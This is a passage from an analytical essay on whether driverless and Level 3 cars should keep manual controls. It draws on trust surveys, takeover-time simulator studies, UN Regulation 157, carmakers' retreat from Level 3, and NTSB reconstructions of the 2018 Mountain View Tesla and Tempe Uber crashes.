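A defender of the argument can answer that trains run on rails, and that taxis and buses normally have a driver who shares the danger. An earlier survey by AAA, the US motoring organisation, supports the point about drivers. METRO Magazine reports that 72% of adults in the survey would feel safer in a self-driving car if they could take over when something went wrong, and 69% would feel safer with a human backup driver. Many people seem to want someone to be able to stop the car, even if it isn't them.

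The usual evidence that a steering wheel eases the fear is *Who's in the Driving Seat?*, a 2015 survey by the consulting firm EY. EY asked 1,000 drivers in Germany whether they could imagine travelling in a vehicle that handles traffic without human intervention, and a little over 40% said they could. The share rose to 66% when drivers were given the option to intervene in an emergency. No single answer on EY's charts drew more than 41%, so the 66% must combine people who said "yes" with people who said "maybe". EY also put both questions to the same drivers, which gave them a chance to reconsider and probably accounts for some of the increase. The rise of about 25 points is still substantial, but it is not a rise in trust as Mayer and colleagues define it, because the option to intervene makes drivers less vulnerable to the car.

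A steering wheel can also worry people if they may have to use it. In Kelley Blue Book's 2016 survey, Level 3 appealed less than Level 4 because drivers distrusted the technology and felt they couldn't fully relax. A wheel could also make passengers feel more in control while making the ride more dangerous. Kristin Schondorf, who led EY's transport practice, told Bloomberg in 2016 that a driverless car may be reacting to something its passenger can't see, and that taking control "could be the thing that harms you".

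Reducing people's fear may not lead them to use the technology either. McKinsey found that 25% to 30% of people whose cars have basic assistance features, such as adaptive cruise control, seldom or never use them, even though they have a steering wheel. Their reasons ranged from enjoying driving to fearing that the technology would fail. Robotaxi passengers, by contrast, ride without any control over the driving. But buying a car is a bigger commitment than taking a taxi, and the McKinsey respondents were more interested in Levels 4 and 5 for shared transport than for their own cars. A steering wheel may therefore do more to persuade buyers than passengers.

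### People who have ridden without a driver

The last step of the argument, from use to justified trust, can now draw on evidence from people with some experience of driverless cars. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* reports a survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and the market research firm J.D. Power (2024) studied robotaxi passengers. Like Batur and Pendyala, both found that people who have ridden in one are far more at ease than people who haven't.

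| Survey | Measure | Have ridden | Have not ridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batur and Pendyala | Somewhat or very comfortable riding alone | 72% | 21% |
| Pew Research Center | Extremely or very comfortable riding | 40% | 5% |
| J.D. Power | Confident when riding in a fully automated vehicle | 76% | 20% |

The Pew figures are lower because they leave out people who were only "somewhat comfortable".

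Much of each gap could exist before anyone gets into the car, since nervous people tend not to book driverless taxis. Riders also differ from other people in age and education. Batur and Pendyala found that 12.8% of people aged 25 to 44 had ridden, against 1.1% of those aged 65 and over, and that people with graduate degrees were nearly six times as likely to have ridden as people with some college education. An earlier robotaxi study by J.D. Power gives better evidence that riding increases trust, because it looked at change within the same person. In that study, 47% of riders said they gained trust during a ride, although this relies on their own accounts.

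Waymo doesn't let passengers use the steering wheel, so if riding does build trust, it can do so without manual controls. A wheel they could use might even make trust harder to build, because a passenger who takes over at every alarming moment never finds out whether the car would have handled the situation safely.

A passenger's own uneventful rides are not enough to show that trust in the car is justified. If a car got into serious trouble on 3% of rides, a passenger would still have about a one in twenty chance of taking 100 rides without incident (0.97 to the power of 100 is 0.048). So 100 good rides can't rule out a rate of trouble that nobody would accept, and most riders have taken far fewer. People can learn from riding how a car behaves around cyclists or roadworks, but they need records from millions of miles to learn how often it crashes. If they base their trust on their own trips,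 they can easily trust the car too much.

Trust in self-driving cars is still an issue among the US public as a whole, although Johanna Zmud, a researcher at the Texas A&M Transportation Institute, told Bloomberg in 2016 that the issue would go away as people gained experience of the technology. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026), based on 2,898 US vehicle owners, reports an index of comfort and purchase intent of 39 out of 100, the same as in 2024. Over those two years, the share who could correctly identify full automation rose from 43% to 58%. The leading worries were personal safety (60%) and how the car would handle emergencies (58%).

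The AAA Foundation found that trust in Levels 4 and 5 to prevent crashes fell between 2019 and 2025, while trust in Level 2, where a person is still the driver, rose. Among 316 drivers who took part both early and late in that period, 57% of those who first preferred Level 5 later chose a lower level. Some of this is ordinary inconsistency, because people at the top of a scale can only move down, but the preference for Level 2 also grew across the full samples.

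Other surveys are slightly more encouraging. Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* reports that 13% of 888 US adults told AAA in 2025 that they would trust a self-driving car, up from 9% in 2024 but below 15% in 2022. The margin of error is 4.4 points, so these differences could be noise. AutoInformed reports that S&P Global's 2025 survey of nearly 8,000 people in eight countries found trust rising gradually from a low level.

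The AAA Foundation suggests that news of robotaxis passing stopped school buses and driving through police scenes may have shaped opinion. That is plausible, but an older result counts against it. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in March 2018, Cox Automotive found that 54% of people who had not heard about such incidents thought roads were safer with human drivers, nearly the same as the 55% among people who had.

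People who have ridden in self-driving cars differ from those who haven't in most attitudes to the cars, but not in the wish for control. Batur and Pendyala found that riders were about three times as likely as non-riders to trust AI-powered transport to be more reliable, and just as likely to want to take over manually if something goes wrong. If people wanted a steering wheel only until they trusted the car, riders should have wanted one less. The condition "if something goes wrong" may explain why they didn't. Someone can expect failures to be very rare and still want a way to respond to one.

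### A little control over an algorithm

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) used forecasting experiments to test whether control changes what people do, which surveys can't show. People often abandon a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than their own judgement. The experiments tested whether letting people adjust the model would help.

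In the first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 real high school students had ranked on a maths test, with a bonus for accuracy. They could use their own forecasts or those of a model they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they couldn't change the model's forecasts, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% when they could overrule 10 of the 20.

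A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how much participants could adjust a model's forecasts. Of those who couldn't adjust them at all, 47% chose to use the model, compared with 71% of those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% of those limited to 5, and 68% of those limited to 2. Even 2 percentiles, a small change compared with the average error of 17.5, was enough to make the model more popular. People seemed to want some control, but the amount made little difference to their choice.

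People who could adjust the model's forecasts were more accurate than people who couldn't, but only because more of them used the model. Their adjustments didn't make its forecasts more accurate. In a third experiment, participants tried one method, saw how well they had done and then chose a method for a second round.

| Method chosen for the second round | Average error, in percentiles |
|---|---|
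| The model, adjusting each forecast by up to 10 | 17.90 |
| The model alone | 18.20 |
| The model, adjusting freely | 20.25 |
| The person's own forecasts | 24.50 |

The difference between the top two is not statistically significant. People chose their own methods, so differences between the groups may also reflect which people chose each method. In the first round, however, the researchers assigned the methods at random, and people who had to use the model alone also did better than people who could adjust it freely.

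Behavioral Scientist's *What to Do When Algorithms Rule* connects these results to self-driving cars, arguing that once the cars are safer than human drivers, people who refuse to use them make the roads more dangerous. By this reasoning, a steering wheel could save lives if it persuaded enough people to switch to self-driving cars, even if every override made the car slightly less safe.

The comparison with forecasting calls for caution. A steering wheel that works at any time is most like free adjustment, which did worse than limited adjustment, and a bad override can kill someone, while a bad forecast costs a few cents. Forecasters also had time to think. The results arguably make a better case for limited controls, such as a stop button or a choice of route and driving style, since people seemed content with very little control. But nobody in these experiments was in a car, and a choice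 of route may do little to comfort a passenger who fears a crash. Designers could also misuse the finding by adding a control that feels powerful but does almost nothing, which would encourage over-trust.

In another experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues offered some participants a model's forecasts and others the forecasts of another person. Letting participants adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share who used them from 46% to 69% for the model and from 21% to 41% for the person. The increases were about the same size, so the wish to adjust doesn't come only from distrust of machines.

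### Distrust of the car and the wish to drive

Bloomberg interviewed two Americans in 2016 who hated the idea of driverless cars. Brian Lesko, a business executive, didn't trust a robot to keep him safe. Dan Sherman, an engineering student, trusted the technology and expected it to take over the roads, but dreaded this because he loved cars and enjoyed controlling them. If surveyed, both men might have said they wanted a steering wheel. Better safety data might change Lesko's answer but would not change Sherman's, because he already thinks the cars will make roads safer.

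The Michigan survey gives a rough idea of how common the second attitude is. Only 5.5% of respondents turned down manual controls, but 9.7% were not at all concerned about riding in a completely self-driving vehicle. Even if everyone who turned down the controls was unconcerned, more than two-fifths of the unconcerned group still wanted them. Completely self-driving cars were the preferred choice of 15.5% of respondents, so at least 10% of the sample wanted both such a car and manual controls. These are minimum figures, and the true ones could be much higher.

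In the 2016 Kelley Blue Book survey, respondents chose between full control of their own vehicle, even if it was less safe for other drivers, and safer roads with less control. The split was 51% for control and 49% for safer roads, which is a tie given the sample size. In the same survey, 63% thought that roads would be safer if self-driving cars were standard, so at least 14% of respondents believed this and still chose control.

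Part of a steering wheel's value is the enjoyment of driving. When EY asked German drivers about the problems with self-driving cars, 58% said the cars would spoil the fun of driving and 44% said they were too unsafe. American drivers may rank these concerns differently. When the AAA Foundation asked drivers about Level 5 cars in 2025, 80.6% were troubled by the possibility of malfunction. Fewer were troubled by losing hands-on driving or by having no control, which the survey listed separately.

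Even people who do distrust the car may not respond much to safety records. In an AAA survey reported by METRO Magazine, 72% would feel safer if they could take over from the car, but only 47% would feel safer if they knew it had passed rigorous testing. People may also doubt that the statistics apply to them. HERE, a company that sells digital maps to carmakers, found that 73% of drivers consider themselves better than most. Some of them must be wrong, but a driver who believes this will not be impressed by a car that beats the average. HERE has a commercial interest in automated driving, so its survey deserves some caution.

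The two attitudes also call for different steering wheels. Sherman would be content with one that works only while the automated driving system is off, but that wheel would not let Lesko take over from the system in an emergency.

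## Can a person take over in time when the car asks?

A steering wheel helps someone like Lesko, who distrusts the car, only if he can use it in time. Taking over should be easiest when the car asks, because the car has already detected a problem. Level 3 automation depends on people being able to do this, and researchers have spent more than a decade using driving simulators to measure how long it takes them.

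The safety argument for takeover has four premises:

1. The car detects early enough that it is reaching a limit.
2. A licensed person who is fit to drive is in the driver's seat.
3. That person works out what is happening on the road before they have to act.
4. They then drive more safely than the car would by stopping itself.

All four premises have to hold on the same occasion. If each held 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold about 81% of the time. Nobody knows the real figures, and they surely vary with the road and the warning. Because of the first premise, takeover also can't help with a hazard the car has missed.

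### From the alert to steady driving

In a meta-analysis of takeover studies, Zhang and colleagues (2019) divide taking over into stages. The driver perceives the signal, makes sense of it, chooses a response, returns hands and feet to the controls, and acts.

A driver who is reading on a tablet when the alert sounds has to look up, put the tablet down and reach for the wheel. Meanwhile, they have to work out which lane they are in, how fast the traffic around them is moving and what has gone wrong. Then they have to decide whether to brake, steer or carry on, and steady the car afterward. In simulator tests with a few seconds' warning, drivers typically look at the road within a second and touch the wheel within two. Understanding the scene takes longer, and a sensor in the steering wheel can't detect whether the driver has understood it.

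Published takeover times therefore differ enormously depending on where the researchers stop the clock. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h or 67 mph), the differences look like this:

| Time | What has happened by then | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | A distracted driver has typically started to brake or steer, if the situation is urgent | 90 metres |
| 10 seconds | A driver who took over at the start may still be weaving | 300 metres |
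| 40 seconds | Driving is back to normal, on the longer estimates | 1,200 metres |

The car still has a competent driver for part of this distance, because a Level 3 system usually keeps control until the person steers or brakes. The risky period therefore starts when the person intervenes. A short takeover time is not always a good sign, since someone who grabs the wheel after two seconds may not yet understand the car's surroundings.

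### Five or seven seconds before a crash scene

In the 2013 paper *Take over!*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested how much warning a fully distracted driver needs. They put 32 BMW employees in a moving simulator that drove itself at 120 km/h on a three-lane freeway. The researchers told them the system was flawless and needed no watching unless it asked for help, and gave them a visually demanding task on a screen. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle in front swerved, revealing a crash that blocked the lane. A tone and an icon alerted half the participants five seconds before they would reach the wreck, and the rest seven seconds before. Another group drove the same road manually and got no alert.

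The analysis left out four participants whose eye movements showed that the crash had caught their attention, so the results describe people who were disengaged.

| | 5 seconds' warning | 7 seconds' warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to first deliberate braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| Average time to first deliberate steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Average peak acceleration, after automated driving | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
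| Average peak acceleration, driving manually | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

Acceleration here includes braking and swerving. High values are a bad sign because a car that uses most of its tyres' grip is close to sliding. People taking over reached two to three times the acceleration of people who had been driving all along. Even with seven seconds, they manoeuvred more violently than manual drivers who had five. Only a minority checked their blind spot before changing lanes. The middle lane was empty, but Gold and colleagues warn that the risk of a collision would otherwise have been high. In the five-second group, three people made unnecessary full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

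Participants who had two more seconds reacted later but still had more time left for the manoeuvre. Their accelerations were somewhat lower, but the difference between the two automated groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.42).

The participants were small groups of young adults (average age about 28) in a simulator, and the comparison with manual driving relies on eight people in one condition and five in the other. The difference from manual driving was still statistically significant. The exact times are less certain, and an older driver, or one who had been disengaged for two hours instead of 14 minutes, might be slower.

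The experiment doesn't test what the car could have done alone, a comparison the fourth premise depends on. At 120 km/h, a car travels 167 metres in five seconds. If it starts braking at once, it can stop in that distance with a steady deceleration of v²/2d, or 3.3 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop. If it holds its speed until the average driver in the five-second group brakes, only 98 metres remain, and stopping takes 5.7 m/s². For the seven-second group, the required decelerations are 2.4 and 4.3 m/s². Waiting for the person therefore meant much harder braking in this scenario. However, the person could also steer around the wreck and continue the trip, which is a real advantage on a busy freeway, but only if they look before they swerve.

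### When there is no hurry

Most takeovers should be less urgent. A feature that drives only on freeways has to hand back control at the exit, and the car knows about the exit miles in advance. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied these non-critical takeovers in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*. According to The Irish Times' *Slow ‘takeover time’ a potential hazard in driverless cars, tests show*, drivers took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to resume control, and those with a second task took much longer than those without one.

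The 25.7-second takeover doesn't mean that anyone would need that long in an emergency, because people with no reason to rush finish what they're doing first. Across the studies in the meta-analysis, takeovers were faster in urgent situations and slower when the driver was holding a device. The range of takeover times matters more for design than the average, because a fixed time limit has to suit the slowest driver the maker is willing to rely on. At 30 metres per second, the slowest person in this study would have travelled 771 metres before resuming control.

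The best evidence on ordinary use comes from *How will drivers interact with vehicles of the future?* (Burnett, Large and Salanitri, 2019), which gave people time to get used to the system. In the study, 49 experienced drivers made a 30-minute simulated commute at the same time on five consecutive days. They brought whatever they would want to use on the way. The car drove part of the route at Level 3 and gave them 60 seconds' notice of planned takeovers.

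Over 80% of the participants used a smartphone, and up to a quarter read books or papers. Some propped a laptop or a book against the steering wheel, and some fell asleep. By the fifth day, they spent less than 20% of the automated driving time looking at the road. Their trust in the car kept rising even though the researchers surprised them with an emergency takeover on the fourth day.

How drivers use the notice they get seems to matter more than how much they get. Burnett and colleagues' participants had a minute's notice before planned takeovers, compared with seven seconds in Gold and colleagues' study, but they still wandered in their lane and drove at erratic speeds in the first ten seconds afterwards. As the week went on, they increasingly spent the minute leisurely putting their things away instead of getting ready to drive. Their driving was arguably better after the emergency takeover,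 which Burnett and colleagues attribute to greater alertness.

Estimates of how long drivers take to return fully to normal driving are longer still. Nees, writing for the World Economic Forum, gives up to 40 seconds. That matches a 2014 simulator experiment by Natasha Merat and colleagues, who found that drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off. Being a little unsteady for that long is probably not very dangerous on an empty, straight road, but it might be for a driver joining heavy traffic at roadworks.

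### Bainbridge's ironies

The problem is older than self-driving cars. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about industrial plant operators and pilots. She argued that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, but leave people the tasks that the designers don't know how to automate. The operator ends up with an odd mix of tasks, and the hardest is stepping in when the automation fails.

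Skills fade without use, so an operator who has spent months watching a machine work is less able to do the job by hand. But the operator takes over when something is wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Better automation makes this worse because failures become rarer, giving operators less practice at handling them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

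As evidence, Nees cites several plane accidents that happened after pilots responded inappropriately to automation failures they could have corrected. Airline pilots regularly train for such failures in simulators, but car owners have no similar training.

One of Bainbridge's worries applies less at Level 3, because the person does not have to watch the road for hours, which people do badly. How much practice they lose depends on how much the system does. An owner whose car drives itself only in freeway traffic jams still drives every day, and takes over at the end of every jam. Burnett and colleagues found that driving after takeovers improved significantly over the five days, so practice evidently helps. But if a system handled whole trips at any speed and in any weather, its owner would have little recent driving experience, and would have to take over mostly in conditions too difficult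 for the system.

### Earlier warnings and better ones

Designers can address this in several ways, and the simplest is to warn people sooner. This works for anything the car can look up on a map. For hazards on the road, sensor range limits how early the car can warn, as Gold and colleagues point out. To give seven seconds' warning at 120 km/h, a car must recognise a hazard 233 metres away, and ten seconds requires 333 metres. A car that warns at the first sign of trouble will also raise more unnecessary alarms, which people learn to ignore.

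The content of the warning also matters. Burnett and colleagues told some drivers only to take control and advised others to check for hazards first. The second group checked their mirrors more, even in the emergency takeover. Drivers also got a hand on the wheel and their eyes on the road sooner when a display showed what the automated driving system was doing. These improvements are simple to make, but the results don't show whether drivers took in what was in the mirrors.

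Nees suggests having the car hand back some control at regular intervals so that the driver stays engaged and ready. This would partly address Bainbridge's concern, but it would interrupt the driver's reading or film, and being free to do such things is presumably why the owner bought the feature.

### Checking that someone is there

The second premise holds only if the person in the seat is awake and sober. Nees reports that people want to nap in self-driving cars, and that a French study found people saw riding while drunk as one of the benefits. The RAC Foundation published the work by Burnett and colleagues, and its director, Steve Gooding, doubts in the foreword that simply advising drivers to stay awake and alert is a viable way to keep them safe.

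*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires cars with automated lane keeping systems to check that the driver is available to take over. These systems drive the car in its lane on roads with a physical barrier between directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. The car must request a takeover if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also look for signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, open eyes, deliberate head or body movements, or use of the controls. Unless at least two of these signs have confirmed the driver's availability within the last 30 seconds, the car must give a distinctive warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must request a takeover.

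Suppose a driver falls asleep just after the car has registered them as available. The car may take 30 seconds to start the warning, 15 more to ask the driver to take over and another ten to begin stopping. In those 55 seconds, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels 1,650 metres. The automated driving system is still working during this time, so the nap is dangerous only if the system reaches one of its limits before the car begins stopping.

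These checks establish only that a person is conscious, which isn't enough to support the third premise. Someone who is drunk or absorbed in a novel still blinks and moves their head. The regulation also requires the car to switch off films and other entertainment on its built-in screens when it issues a takeover request. This doesn't stop the person from using a phone, the most popular device in the study by Burnett and colleagues, or reading a paperback.

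### The takeover sequence in UN Regulation 157

The last safeguard is for the car to stop if nobody responds. Regulation 157 sets out the sequence.

| Time after the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Signals the driver and keeps driving, perhaps more slowly |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the signal more insistent |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Switches on the hazard lights and starts to stop, if the driver has not taken over |
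| About 17.5 seconds, if it was still doing 30 metres per second | Comes to a standstill and switches the system off |

The car must aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² during this stop. It may brake harder only in brief jolts to get the driver's attention or in cases of severe failure. It stops in its own lane unless it can safely change lanes to reach somewhere better. The driver can take over at any point, and the system must make sure they are holding the steering wheel when they switch it off.

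The timing of the request depends on the problem. For an event known in advance, such as a freeway exit, the car must ask early enough to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. For roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, it must ask as soon as it detects them. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power, it may begin to stop immediately.

The distance to a standstill is vt + v²/2a, where v is the speed, t the ten seconds of waiting and a the deceleration.

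| Speed | Distance while waiting 10 seconds | Distance while braking at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m |
| 95 km/h | 264 m | 87 m | 351 m |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m |

The car will need less room if it slows down while it waits, and more if it brakes more gently. The first and last rows show the regulation's original and later speed limits. According to the United Nations treaty record, the regulation entered into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records the adoption of an amendment that raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes. At that speed, a car whose driver does not respond travels more than half a kilometre before it stops.

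The driver may reach the hazard before the ten seconds are up. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve by itself, and the regulation counts any braking harder than 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. It also requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid. A car that came upon the crash scene in Gold and colleagues' study would therefore have to respond to the wreck, whatever the person was doing. The rule was apparently written so that safety would not depend on a driver with a tablet reacting in two seconds.

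### When asking is safer than stopping

That brings back the fourth premise. Suppose the driver responds in time with probability p. Let B be the amount by which a successful takeover reduces the risk, compared with the car stopping at once. Let D be the extra risk if the driver doesn't respond and the car has to stop later, with less room. Asking is the safer choice when

pB > (1 − p)D.

At a freeway exit, D is close to zero because the car asks early enough that it can still stop before the exit. Even a slow or unreliable driver is worth asking, since otherwise the car would stop on the freeway needlessly. With a wreck 167 metres ahead, D is large and B is doubtful. B can even be negative if the person swerves without looking. With a driver who responds 90% of the time, asking is worthwhile only if B is more than a ninth of D.

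By this reasoning, takeover is most useful for continuing a trip or keeping the car from stopping in a dangerous place. It is least useful for avoiding a crash seconds away, which is what many people imagine when they ask for a steering wheel. But nobody has measured B and D on real roads. Simulator studies mostly estimate p and how well people drive after taking over, and they rarely compare takeover with letting the car stop itself.

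A defender of takeover can reply that stopping in a live lane at freeway speeds is dangerous, and that a driver who is somewhat unsteady for half a minute is still better than a stationary car with traffic coming up behind it. This argument is strong when the car can stop only in its lane, but it weakens as cars become able to reach the shoulder by themselves. Wherever the car stops, Regulation 157 does not let it drive off again without manual input, so a person needs the controls even after a failed takeover.

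### Level 3 cars on the market

Dnistran, in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, describes Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, which arrived in late 2023, as the first Level 3 system in the United States. It worked only on certain highways in Nevada and California, at up to 40 mph, in daylight and good weather, and with readable road markings. Owners paid $2,500 a year for it. Carscoops reports that the system's top speed in Germany was later 95 km/h (59 mph).

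These restrictions make takeovers much safer. At 40 mph a car covers 179 metres in ten seconds, and in a traffic jam it will usually be going far slower. Stopping in lane also surprises other drivers less when they are also moving slowly. But the restrictions meant owners couldn't use the system on an open freeway, where they might most have wanted to stop driving.

In January 2026, Mercedes paused Drive Pilot and left it out of the new S-Class. It told WardsAuto that it had reassessed the system's value to customers and the US rules, which require makers to get Level 3 approved state by state. At the time, it still planned a later Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 mph. By November, according to 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, intended to skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4, with production after 2030.

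BMW has also pulled back. Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, reports that it isn't offering its system on the updated 7 Series because demand was weak, though it is still developing the technology. *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, an article in the German trade magazine Autohaus, describes both companies as leaving Level 3 "for now". Stellantis, which owns Jeep and Peugeot, announced in February 2025 that its system was ready, but has since shelved the project over cost, technical challenges and uncertain demand, according to 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026).

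| Maker | Position on Level 3 in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | Dropped Drive Pilot from the new S-Class and EQS; plans to go straight to Level 4 |
| BMW | Not offering it on the updated 7 Series; development continues |
| Stellantis | Shelved its system before any car with it went on sale |
| BYD | Testing on roads |
| General Motors | Plans an "eyes-off" system for 2028, which could be Level 3 or Level 4 |

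By contrast, the Chinese carmaker BYD is testing Level 3 driving at 120 km/h. TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) reports that it has put several vehicles on the road under the permit. A test permit is still far from a product, but 120 km/h is the speed Gold and colleagues used in their experiment, and three times the typical speed of a slow-moving jam.

None of the three companies that pulled back has blamed failed takeovers, so their decisions are weak evidence about safety. Takeover does affect cost, though, because a Level 3 car has to keep driving for at least several seconds after something breaks, while the person gets ready. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes would have to add fully redundant steering, braking and power systems to reach Level 3. Makers must therefore pay for much of the equipment of a driverless car, even though customers still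 have to stay awake.

Mercedes is instead selling a Level 2 system that can drive on city streets as well as highways, while the driver keeps their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road. This makes the car cheaper to build and useful in more places. It also means the driver must again supervise constantly, with no guarantee that the car will alert them before they need to take over.

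## Crash records: owners supervising, trained test drivers, and no driver at all

A driver supervising a Level 2 system, like the one Mercedes now sells, has to notice the car's mistakes and override it. Test drivers in prototypes do the same job with more training, and in a driverless taxi nobody on board does it. All three arrangements are in use on public roads, so there is some evidence of how often a person at the wheel prevents a crash or fails to.

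### Google's employees on the freeway

In the fall of 2012, Google let employees from outside its self-driving team use its automated Lexus cars for the freeway part of their commute. Waymo's *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes the trial. The volunteers drove onto the freeway, settled into a lane and switched the system on. Google told them the technology was at an early stage and they had to watch the road all the time. They signed forms promising to do so and knew cameras were filming them.

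The volunteers loved the cars and soon stopped paying attention. One turned around at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop because his phone needed charging. The Drive reports that another took a nap. It quotes John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, as saying that drivers found it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness". The company considered ways to keep drivers engaged, but decided to build cars that would never need a person to intervene.

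Waymo's account doesn't include the number of volunteers or how often they looked away. Waymo also had another reason for its decision: it wanted to serve people who can't drive. And because it sells driverless rides, it benefits from the account. Most car owners may well do worse than the volunteers, since they haven't signed a promise to pay attention and have no employer watching them on camera. But Google's employees may have trusted Google's technology more than other people would.

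The trial is evidence against relying on a person to supervise, but weaker evidence against letting a person intervene in a car that doesn't rely on them. A Level 2 car loses a safeguard it needs when its driver looks away, while a Level 4 car whose passenger looks away is no less safe than it would be without a steering wheel.

### The Mountain View crash

On March 23, 2018, a Tesla Model X running Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, crashed on a freeway in Mountain View, California, killing its 38-year-old driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the seconds before the crash. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020).

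| Time before impact | Distance left | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.9 seconds | 171 metres | Autopilot steered left, towards the paved triangle between the freeway and an exit ramp |
| 3.9 seconds | 114 metres | The car was fully inside the triangle and, with no vehicle ahead, began accelerating from 62 mph towards its set speed of 75 mph |
| 0 seconds | 0 metres | The car hit the end of a concrete barrier at 71 mph |

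The car gave no warning during this time, and its emergency braking did not activate. The driver neither braked nor steered. The steering wheel registered no force from his hands, although it can miss hands resting lightly on it. A game was open on his phone, and the phone's data use was consistent with online play.

He had enough time to prevent the crash. With 114 metres left, a steady deceleration of about 3.3 m/s² would have stopped the car before the barrier. If he had taken 1.5 seconds to react, he would have needed about 5.3 m/s², which is hard braking but possible in an ordinary car on a dry road.

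He had also corrected what seems to have been the same mistake twice before. On February 27 and March 19, during his morning commute, Autopilot steered left in what appeared to be the same area, and he steered back within two seconds. The data included no locations, so the NTSB inferred the area from his routine. The car detected his hands on the wheel both times. On March 19 he texted a friend that Autopilot "almost led me to hit the median again this morning".

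Few comparisons in crash records are this close, because the driver and car were the same and the fault probably was too. The steering wheel worked when he was holding it, but knowing about the fault, and having corrected it four days earlier, did not keep him watching the road.

The two successful overrides came to light only because investigators were looking into his death. When an owner corrects a mistake and drives on, there is usually no crash report, so crash investigations will miss most of the cases in which a steering wheel helped.

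Tesla's check on drivers' attention was weak. In these conditions, the car showed its first visual alert only after three minutes without detecting the driver's hands, which is more than three miles at 65 mph. The NTSB concluded that force on the steering wheel is a poor measure of whether someone is paying attention. Tesla later made the alerts come sooner, including one for drivers with no hands on the wheel when the car detects unusual lane markings. The NTSB could not determine whether Tesla's software changes would have prevented the crash.

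The driver's death was due partly to his inattention and partly to a wrecked crash cushion in front of the barrier. Another driver had hit the cushion at over 75 mph eleven days earlier and survived, and California had not replaced it. The NTSB thought the Tesla driver would most likely have survived if the cushion had been working.

The NTSB also investigated three other crashes in which Autopilot was active. In Williston and Delray Beach, Florida, drivers died when their cars went under semitrailers crossing the road. In Culver City, California, a Tesla hit a parked fire truck at 31 mph, about half a second after its collision warning sounded. All three drivers had working controls, and the NTSB attributed each crash partly to the driver's inattention and overreliance on the automation.

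Four investigations can't show whether supervised systems crash more or less often than ordinary cars, because the NTSB chose these cases after the crashes had happened. The NTSB did think regulation was too lax. In 2020 it urged the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to evaluate Autopilot for foreseeable misuse and to require better driver monitoring in all new Level 2 cars. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, warned in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* that the monotony of supervising wears down people's attention and that many drivers trust these systems too much.

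### The Tempe crash

A trained test driver, who ought to supervise better than an owner, can still fail to watch the road. On March 18, 2018, five days before the Mountain View crash, an automated Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The test driver was watching a television show on her phone, although Uber's rules required her to watch the road with her hands hovering over the steering wheel and her foot over the brake.

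The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

| Time relative to impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before | The system detected the pedestrian but classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds before | It kept changing the classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded her previous movements each time |
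| 1.2 seconds before | It recognised an emergency and began a one-second pause before taking any action |
| 0.2 seconds before | It sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 seconds before | The test driver began to steer, at 39 mph |
| 0.7 seconds after | She braked |

The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Police calculated that the car could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop from 44 mph in about 21 metres. The car covered that distance in 1.1 seconds, so full braking at least 1.1 seconds before impact would have stopped it in time. If she needed 1.5 seconds to react, the driver had to notice the pedestrian at least 2.6 seconds before impact, but she looked up about one second before.

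Uber had designed the system to depend on her. Its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, so in an emergency the system paused for a second while it checked the hazard or the driver took control. It didn't alert her when the pause began. If the braking it was allowed to use could not prevent the collision, it would not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

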